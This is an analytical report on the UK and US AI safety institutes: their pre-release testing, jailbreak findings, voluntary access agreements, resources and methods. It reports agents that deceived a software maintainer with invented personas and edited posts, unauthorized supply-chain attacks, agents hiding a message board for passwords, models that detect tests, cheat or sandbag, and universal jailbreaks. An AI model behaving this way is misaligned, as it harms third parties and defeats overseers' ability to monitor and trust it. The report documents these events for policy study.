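The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and published the results a week after it went on sale, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for letting anyone download it. They had also tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024, before those models were released. For some time those were the only two popular models on which AISI had published performance tests, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes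 a test on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the leading models achieved for 20 of the flaws on average. But its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. That was a useful warning to people who defend networks, even if Moonshot AI ignored it.

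### Biology, safeguards and persuasion

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. AISI wrote over 280 open-ended questions about designing and running biology experiments. People with doctorates scored 38 percent. Models passed that score in 2024, and the best of them later scored 60 percent higher than it, or about 61 percent.

A model that gives good answers may still not help a beginner, so AISI compared non-experts who used frontier models with others who had only the internet. Both groups were asked to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 34 percent of the model group would have. Carrying out such a plan is harder than writing it. AISI has also seen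 novices succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, but the report does not give their success rates.

AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of forbidden request, in every system whose safeguards they tested, though some systems were much harder to break than others. An expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system, using a jailbreak that was already public. Getting such answers from another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. Requests outside biology were often much easier to get through, and more capable models were not reliably better protected. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours of expert work required may soon stop being much of a barrier.

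AISI has also studied how AI changes people's minds. Its first paper in the journal *Science*, published in December 2025, reported experiments with over 76,000 participants on what makes AI persuasive (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). Large samples are useful here because one conversation usually shifts opinions only a little, and a study needs about four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. The trends report adds that models were becoming more persuasive while more people were using them to look into political issues.

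### Agents that targeted real people

AISI made one of its most worrying findings by accident. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated computer networks) in 122 runs with seven models, which had access to the internet. In ten of the runs, agents (models that act on their own over many steps) took 19 actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

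In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or told it not to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists mistakes in the setup, including instructions that sometimes made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but in some runs the agent misbehaved even with correct instructions. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected effort, so nine runs in 43 is a poor estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere.

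The public learned something important from this incident about models that companies were already using, but AISI's testing had also put outsiders at risk. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access. In September it tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of attack, this time in simulations.

### Did developers act on the findings?

Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament in a written answer that the British institute, AISI, has found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic addressed before release (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A minister's statement to Parliament is some evidence, but Narayan gave no example, and the question was about a different subject, incidents in critical infrastructure.

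Cavanaugh and Camilleri give a more definite figure, writing that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. They link to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, but the performance review in that report gives only the number of models AISI tested, its staff and its budget, with no count of vulnerabilities. The figure does appear in a review of 2025 by Beaumont, AISI's director, who wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. So the number seems to be AISI's own, and it covers one area of work with two companies.

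It is also hard to know what AISI counts as a vulnerability. In the same paragraph, Beaumont says a joint exercise with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000. One universal jailbreak may matter more than thousands of small weaknesses, and a total is informative only if readers know how serious the flaws were and whether they still work.

AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of how AISI and the American center had helped them find and fix weaknesses. The companies had given the testers private tools and details of their safeguards. Since the companies themselves confirm this help, it is reasonable to believe that the institutes found real flaws and that the companies fixed some of them. It is much less clear how many they fixed and how well the fixes held up.

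A finding about one OpenAI model could have a lasting effect on later ones. In 2026 AISI's testers found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. When OpenAI prepares a new model, it checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work. If those checks include AISI's jailbreak, later models will have to resist it too.

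OpenAI's safeguards did improve. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. But the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits new training methods and "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" together, so an outsider can't tell how much of the gain came from AISI, other outside testers or OpenAI's own staff. Nor can an outsider tell how much AISI contributed to the rise from ten minutes to seven hours in its biology tests. AISI links such progress to extra layers of protection and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix jailbreaks, in which it took part. But it does not name the two systems, and they may come from different companies.

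None of these accounts describes a company that delayed a launch because of an institute's finding. The closest is a claim in the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that AISI's work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". A company might postpone a release without saying so publicly, but fixes to safeguards are the only effect on developers with much evidence behind it.

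Some findings arrive too late to affect a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both statements may be true, because OpenAI's evidence included a simulation based on more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, while AISI looked at one serious kind of misbehavior. A customer deciding how much freedom to give the model would want to know both.

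### Is this free testing for companies?

AISI says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic is meant to inform governments and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. The companies can afford to hire skilled attackers for the second purpose themselves, so it is fair to ask why British taxpayers should pay for it. A company learns exactly which attack worked and can tell its customers that a government has tested the product, while the public usually learns much less. In its trends report, AISI describes an expert breaking one system in ten minutes, but readers cannot tell which system because AISI chose not to compare named models or developers.

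The public may gain from paying for safety tests even if the companies could afford to run them. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders, so its developer has too little reason to look for flaws and may end the search too early. Whether AISI's tests add to the company's own or replace them matters more than the company's ability to pay. If AISI reports 40 flaws before a launch and the company would have found 30 of them itself in time, the public gains only from the other ten. Even that gain could disappear if the company cuts its own testing because it expects AISI to do the work.

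Both companies also test their own models, so the dozens of vulnerabilities Beaumont mentions suggest that AISI finds flaws the companies miss. But the companies may have been about to find some of them anyway. Neither AISI nor DSIT says what share of the vulnerabilities the companies fixed, although the value of this part of AISI's work depends on that share.

The objection is much weaker against the institutes' other work. DeepSeek had no reason to pay for a test showing that its model was further behind than it claimed, and OpenAI had little reason to publicize Astra's attacks in simulations. A study of persuasion with 76,000 participants does not fix flaws in any company's product. A single company could not easily have made AISI's comparisons over time, because its rivals would be unlikely to let it test their models with the filters off. Universities and charities can do some of this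 work, but they rarely get that kind of access.

Governments and businesses can also use these findings to protect themselves without any help from developers. The jump in hacking skill in April 2026 prompted international warnings, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organizations to improve their basic defenses and use AI to defend themselves.

On this evidence, the public benefits most from the results that institutes publish about named models, and it has to take the value of the private safeguard tests largely on trust. AISI could make those tests easier to judge, without revealing any jailbreaks, by publishing how many serious flaws it reported for each model and how many remained when it retested the model after launch.

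## What follows from access being voluntary?

AISI has tested closed models before release only when their developers agreed, and a developer can refuse or later withdraw access without breaking a law. Developers therefore decide much of what an institute gets to see. In the autumn of 2026 it became clear that the government of a developer's home country can decide this too.

### What developers have promised

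AI companies first promised outside testing before the institutes existed. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, told the Biden administration that independent experts would help test their systems before release. At Bletchley Park that November, several of them agreed that governments should also have a role in testing. They set no timetable, and in April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not yet given AISI a model to test before release.

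A month later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models before releasing them and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments. An American company could keep these promises without showing a model to AISI.

The US agreements of August 2024 were more specific. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding giving the American institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute planned to work with AISI to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, but the first tests followed within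 months.

On 5 May 2026 the American center announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. The center had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's directives, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

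In Britain, AISI's parent department, DSIT, has published memoranda with three developers. The first was the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services* reported that Anthropic and AISI would continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China* reported that OpenAI was already sharing its frontier models with AISI and that the new agreement added a program for sharing technical information. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It runs for 36 months and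 is also voluntary and not legally binding.

### What the terms leave to the developer

The table sets what developers promised beside what the published terms or announcements leave open.

| Agreement | What developers promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, July 2023 | Independent experts will help test models before release | Which experts, when and for how long |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | To assess risks and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Whether any institute gets access |
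| US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release | Which models count as major, how early, which version, what gets published |
| UK memorandum with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for 36 months | Timing, version, depth and publication |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluations before and after release | How early, how long, which version, what gets published |

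These gaps affect test results. Testers sometimes get only five days now, and a developer could give them even less without breaking any of the terms in the table. If a developer also handed over only an early version with its filters switched on, the testers would probably underestimate the model that customers get. The developer could still truthfully say that a government institute had tested its model before release.

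Some of this vagueness is reasonable. In August 2024 nobody could have known how much time testers would need for an agent that works alone for hours. But vague terms make it hard for outsiders to notice when access gets worse, because a shorter test or a weaker version of the model breaks no published promise.

### Who has stayed out

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose open models the institutes have tested, appear in none of these agreements. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, did sign the Seoul commitments. Meta signed both sets of pledges but is not one of the five companies in NIST's announcements.

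The American government also runs a security review of new models that covers only closed ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Officials met technology companies on 4 August 2026 to settle how the review would work. It applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the main developers of closed models, while Meta and Nvidia are working on open ones.

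This is the opposite of what the public needs. An early test is worth more for an open model than for a closed one, because developers can't withdraw an open model after its release. Institutes can and do test open models freely afterward, but by then they can only warn people.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, the US government had begun to control who could use the newest models. In June it imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off users abroad. Jones (2026) explains in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the Commerce Department was worried people could get around the models' safeguards. The same month, White House officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider launch. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to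 limit next model release* (2026) that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. By July, Constantin (2026) was describing the administration in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* as dictating which companies got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving AISI access. According to Jones, Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarizes a Financial Times report that comparable American organizations did get access. Anthropic gave no reason. Its launch announcement said only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access in the US and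 abroad as quickly as possible.

AISI can test an open model, or one on general sale, after launch without the developer's approval. Mythos 5.1 never went on general sale, so AISI needed Anthropic's approval to test it even after release.

The Cabinet Office replied mildly that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that British officials privately feared that American companies were turning protectionist and that only the US government would review frontier models.

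People outside the government were blunter. The Next Web quotes Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, shutting AISI out harms people in every country, because the better-equipped tester does not get to test the model. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more decisions like it, since Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

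On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the Claude launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

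The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. A senior official also gave Politico the reason "Because they're American companies" and described the request as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model.

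The stated aim makes some sense. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might find some in American government systems, and officials would want to fix those first. But that is a reason to delay AISI's access rather than deny it, and AISI has little time to spare. If testers have only five days with a model before launch, and the American review takes four of them, AISI can do little more than a quick check.

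The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped its objection after Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes. AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Donald Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the change, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

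Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the newspaper reports of 24 September and 11 October, and the real interruption was probably longer. When access returned, at least 40 days had passed since the release of Mythos 5.1. It is also unclear whether the White House's request caused Anthropic to withhold that model. Butcher writes that it did, but the request became public more than three weeks after the release, and nobody has published the date it was made. AISI kept working in the meantime, and on 28 September it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

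The interruption took only a request from an office in the White House, without a new law or a public decision, and Anthropic, at least, appears to have complied. AISI's requests for access are formally just as voluntary, but the American government had shown in June that it could cut off a company's foreign customers. AISI has no comparable power over an American developer. Since October the companies have again had permission to show AISI their models, but they are still not required to.

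### Which developers would take part?

Even without political pressure, a voluntary test may miss the models that most need testing. Suppose that taking part is worth 10 to a developer, in any unit. It gets expert help in finding flaws, and it gains goodwill with a government that may also be a customer. Google's memorandum with the British government, for instance, also covers a possible version of its Gemini models for government departments, though DSIT adds that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for contracts. Suppose also that a bad report costs the developer 50 in lost sales and delays. If p is the chance of a bad report, the developer expects to gain

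10 − 50p,

which is positive only if p is below 20 percent. A developer that sees a higher risk of a bad report will stay away.

Take ten developers whose chances of a bad report are 5 percent, 10 percent and so on up to 50 percent. Only the three safest take part, since the developer at exactly 20 percent has nothing to gain. The institute can expect 0.3 bad reports, the sum of their chances, compared with 2.75 if all ten took part. It therefore misses almost nine-tenths of the problems it could have found, and its published record makes the industry look much safer than it is.

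A better test can make this worse. If the institute doubles its chance of finding a serious flaw in any model, the three developers' chances of a bad report rise to 10, 20 and 30 percent. Only one still gains by taking part, so the expected number of bad reports falls to 0.1. Keeping the findings private has the opposite effect, because a developer may then lose only 20 from a bad report, and every developer whose chance of one is below 50 percent will take part.

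| Type of test | Developers taking part | Expected bad reports |
|---|---|---|
| Published results, cost of a bad report 50 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |
| The same, but twice as likely to find a flaw | 1 of 10 | 0.10 |
| Private results, cost of a bad report 20 | 9 of 10 | 2.25 |
| All developers take part in the original test | 10 of 10 | 2.75 |

An institute that depends on developers to volunteer access has a reason to keep its worst findings private, even if its staff care only about safety. If it does, developers fix more flaws, but citizens learn less about each product. AISI's decision not to name the systems whose safeguards it broke fits this pattern, although AISI may have had other reasons, such as to avoid showing attackers which system is weakest.

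The numbers in this example are invented, and the leading American companies have behaved better than it would lead us to expect. OpenAI and Anthropic kept sharing models after AISI had found jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. For them, the benefit of taking part may be much larger than 10, or the harm from a bad report much smaller than 50. A developer also may not know its own chance of a bad report, which is one reason to want the test. The example better fits companies that have little contact with governments or expect a bad result. It also applies to individual models, because a company can submit four models that it trusts and have reason to withhold a fifth.

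### Would silence give a bad model away?

Economists have a strong reply to this worry. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, argued that sellers who can prove their quality will end up doing so, because buyers treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers have models with safety ratings of 1 (the worst), 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own rating and can have an institute confirm it for free. Customers pay more for a model they believe is safer. If no developer publishes its rating, customers assume the average, 3, so the developers rated 4 and 5 gain by publishing. Customers can then work out that the silent developers are rated 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the developer rated 3 gains by publishing too. The remaining two average 1.5, so the developer rated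 2 also publishes. The developer rated 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, but customers can infer its rating because it is the only one that hasn't published.

Under voluntary testing, the safest AI developers might take part to distinguish themselves, and the others might then follow one by one so as not to look worse than they are. Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked for AI models, the public would learn as much from voluntary testing as from compulsory testing.

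But customers have to notice that a developer has kept quiet and draw the right conclusion. Suppose only one customer in five does this, while the other four assume that any silent developer is average. If the developers rated 1 and 2 say nothing, the attentive customers value their models at 1.5 and the rest value them at 3. The average is 2.7, which is more than either developer would get by publishing its true rating, so the process stops there and the two least safe developers keep their ratings hidden.

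Rational apathy makes this kind of inattention likely. Someone with no reason to read test reports also has no reason to track which models lack one. The people at risk from a model may also not be its customers, in which case they can't withhold their business.

Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more when the guess was high. If the theory held, first players would reveal every number except perhaps 1.

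In fact, players usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Guessers were not skeptical enough when the other player said nothing and tended to guess too high, so players benefited from hiding low numbers. Most players who hid a number seem to have understood this, because their beliefs about how others would guess were accurate on average. Guessers became more skeptical when they learned the true number after each round.

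The players had simple rules, money at stake and nothing else to think about. Consumers have a harder task, and there is evidence that they make the same mistake. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, 2012) examined films that studios had withheld from critics before release. These films earned more at the American box office than comparable films reviewed in advance, which suggests that some filmgoers did not take the missing reviews as a warning.

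None of this research concerned AI developers, so applying it to them is an inference. The inference seems fair for ordinary citizens. They get almost none of the feedback that helped the players learn, because nobody later announces how dangerous an untested model was. The inference is weaker for banks, large corporate customers and journalists, who have more reason to pay attention. The Financial Times, for example, reported within about a week that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1.

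Even attentive people had trouble interpreting that silence. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that unraveling can fail when the audience knows that a silent company might have nothing to disclose, because a company with bad news then looks the same as one with no news. The White House's request had a similar effect, because it gave OpenAI and Anthropic an innocent reason for not taking part. American policy is the more likely reason Anthropic didn't take part, since American organizations did get the model and the White House made the same request of OpenAI. But AISI had published its report on Mythos 5's actions against real people four weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, so a suspicious reader could suppose that the company wanted to avoid another bad report. Anthropic gave no reason, so outsiders can't rule out either explanation.

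### The case for voluntary access

The best argument for voluntary access is that willing companies share things institutes could hardly force them to reveal. Institutes can also start sooner. AISI began testing models without waiting for Parliament to define a frontier model or decide what a test should include. A law written in 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots and might not have covered agents that invent people to pressure a software maintainer. NIST similarly says the American agreements leave room to respond quickly as AI advances.

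Candor may matter even more than speed. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make engineers explain where they think the model is weak. An unwilling company might give testers only what the law requires and bring a lawyer to every meeting. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that voluntary work in 2025 gave the British and American testers deep access to the companies' systems.

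The aftermath of AISI's incident in July is a good example of such candor. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reported end of the interruption, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report from AISI. Anthropic examined the nine runs in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people or organizations to learn what they revealed about the model's alignment. It could have blamed the incident entirely on AISI's test, in which the model had internet access and none of the usual cyber safeguards. A regulator could have demanded a report, but perhaps not one in which the company questioned its own model.

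Willing companies can also share information unrelated to a particular launch. Google DeepMind agreed to exchange information with AISI on signs that AI progress is accelerating and on its economic effects. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes the partnership as foundational research on security and safety. Joint research depends on people wanting to work together, so a legal duty to take part would add little.

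Most of this evidence comes from companies and governments describing their own partnerships, and nobody has compared these companies with similar ones that are legally required to cooperate. The benefits also come from the companies that were already the most willing. Voluntary access doesn't give an institute an early look at DeepSeek's next model, for example. It also lets a company choose its examiner, though the one it chooses may be excellent. Semafor reported that, in the week the public learned AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another organization that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

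The argument that companies are more candid when access is voluntary is convincing for joint research and for conversations about a model's weak points. It is much less convincing for the basic step of giving testers the finished model by a set date, which depends more on punctuality than on candor. A law could in principle require only that step and leave deeper cooperation voluntary, though some companies might then become less forthcoming.

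## Do the institutes have the expertise and resources to judge the models?

Access to a finished model is of little use to testers who lack the people, computers or methods to examine it. AISI has much better resources than the American center, though neither can spend as much as a developer.

### Pay and hiring

In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. At the top of that range, about half the pay was an allowance for technical skill on top of an ordinary civil service salary. That year OpenAI and Anthropic advertised many research jobs in San Francisco at more than $300,000, not counting shares. The US government capped most civil service salaries at $195,200, so the American center could offer its senior specialists roughly what AISI offered.

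The AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown quickly. When its first chair arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, its department had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30, and it now has over 100 technical staff. Early recruits included senior people from Google DeepMind and Oxford. Hiring from developers brings in knowledge of how they work, but it can also create conflicts of interest.

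Special hiring rules helped AISI recruit technical staff. British law normally requires departments to fill civil service jobs on merit through fair and open competition, which can take months. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this requirement, allows exceptions, such as temporary appointments when a department urgently needs rare skills. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite its lower pay, and link to the Commission's account of urgent and specialist recruitment. A temporary post may suit a researcher who wants a break from a better-paid career, but if many specialists leave after two years, AISI has to keep replacing people who have only just learned how to test models well.

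Departures have done more harm at the US center. A new director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after three months. The head of its parent institute now also runs the center, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. The center's $10 million a year would pay for about 40 specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, with nothing left for computing. At that size, five resignations could remove everyone who knows how to test for biological risks.

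The center has also stopped publishing its tests, so it is hard to tell how much their quality has suffered. Its joint work with AISI on Kimi K3 in July was careful. But when the center announced agreements with three more developers in May, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what testing standards the center would use, and the center has had little stable leadership since then to set them.

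### Computing power

Most tests are cheap to run. An attempt at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, costs about $85 with a closed model. Ten attempts with each of seven models would cost about $6,000, which even the American center can afford.

Testing costs more when testers let a model work for longer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing changes how capable a model appears, which tasks it can solve and how fast frontier capabilities seem to advance. The same comparison could cost up to $60,000 with a limit ten times as high. AISI has released a free tool that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough, which saves money for tests whose results are still uncertain.

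Research that involves training models or studying their inner workings needs far more computing power. AISI can use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which it shares with academic researchers. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive said the company would have well over a million chips by the end of that year. AISI therefore cannot realistically repeat a developer's training experiments at full scale.

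Developers can also use their computing power to check their own records. After finding that Claude had reached the open internet during some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of similar cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. An institute could not have done this from outside, because it would have needed the transcripts as well as the computing power.

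### Short testing windows

In AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the institute sorted its tests into three tiers.

| Tier | Work involved | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days |
| Standard | Custom prompting, new attacks, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies with human users | Several weeks |

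Even the light tier of testing takes one or two weeks once quality checks and reporting are included. AISI's tools have improved since then, but testers who get five days with a model probably still have to rely mostly on automated tests. The light tests are meant to show where testers need to look more closely, but if they find something alarming on the fourth day, they have no time to do that before launch.

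Some behavior takes longer to appear than any of these windows allow. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before employees used it widely as an agent, but the most worrying behavior emerged only when the company later monitored its internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic acknowledged that long-running tasks on a network were hard to test thoroughly in a short time. The think tank concludes that tests before release remain necessary but that control should rest mainly on gradual release and continued monitoring.

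### Prompts alone, or the inside of the model

With the simplest access, testers send a model text and read its replies, as any customer can. Deeper access might include a version without filters, the model's private reasoning, the numbers the network computes as it runs, or permission to train a copy further.

The difference matters most if a model hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published an experiment on ten ways of detecting it. One team trained some of five models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Methods that used only the models' answers failed because the altered models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Further training worked better, and a single correct example was enough to restore full performance. But models that had not been trained to underperform sometimes improved too, so an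 improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

Because the researchers created the sandbagging, the experiment is evidence of how hard sandbagging is to detect, not of how often real models do it. Testers can train any open model they download, but they need the developer's permission to train a closed one, and the published agreements do not commit developers to giving it.

### What a failed attempt proves

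A model that completes a task has shown it can do it, but a failure is much harder to interpret. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes successes as a lower bound on what the model can do.

GLM-5.2 failed all ten of its attempts to take over AISI's simulated network. A model with a true success rate of p would fail ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 26 percent. Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time. With a hundred failures in a row, the success rate that meets the same 5 percent threshold would fall to about 3 percent, but an attacker who made another hundred attempts at that rate would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

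This calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the same prompts, tools and computing budget as the testers. An attacker with a better method could outperform the testers, and AISI's finding about computing limits shows that a larger budget alone can change the result. More attempts by the testers don't remove this uncertainty. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe, and later evidence gives little reason to change that judgment.

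### Models that notice the test or cheat

In April 2026 AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off software environment) to see what it could learn about its surroundings. AISI had taken steps to conceal them, but the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that knows AISI is testing it could behave better than it would for a customer, and a good result would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

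The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that takes the real world for a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid.

AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model might earn a point by finding the answer in a file the testers left behind instead of breaking into the target. Cheating can inflate a model's scores and sandbagging lowers them, so testers cannot correct for both by adjusting every score in the same direction.

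To judge a model, institutes have to read what it did. A single attempt on AISI's simulated network can use 100 million tokens, or roughly 750 long novels, and nobody can read that much for each run. AISI has released two free tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help evaluators find the parts worth reading closely. Institutes increasingly need AI to review what the tested model did, and they then need to know how often that review misses something.

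### Dangers before any release

An institute that waits to test a finished model shortly before launch would miss harm that starts earlier, inside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that took part in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face used one of OpenAI's internal software systems as a message board. They shared passwords and ways of attacking systems for weeks, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. When OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, the agents created another.

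In November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed weak controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in British policy. AISI had expressed a similar view in a statement of 12 October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and that dangers were now emerging during development itself. AISI proposed to work with developers on better practices, which might later become formal standards, and said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

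By July 2026, AISI staff had been attacking the monitors that developers use on their own AI systems, to find what the monitors missed. This seems a better use of outside experts than testing models on more puzzles, since a good monitor protects a company during the months when no institute is present. But it requires even more trust from the developer than giving early access to a model does.

### AISI's own incident

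The incident between 25 and 28 July 2026, when agents acted against real people during AISI's tests, also raises doubts about the institute's competence. AISI had not set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked, and it noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff then stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

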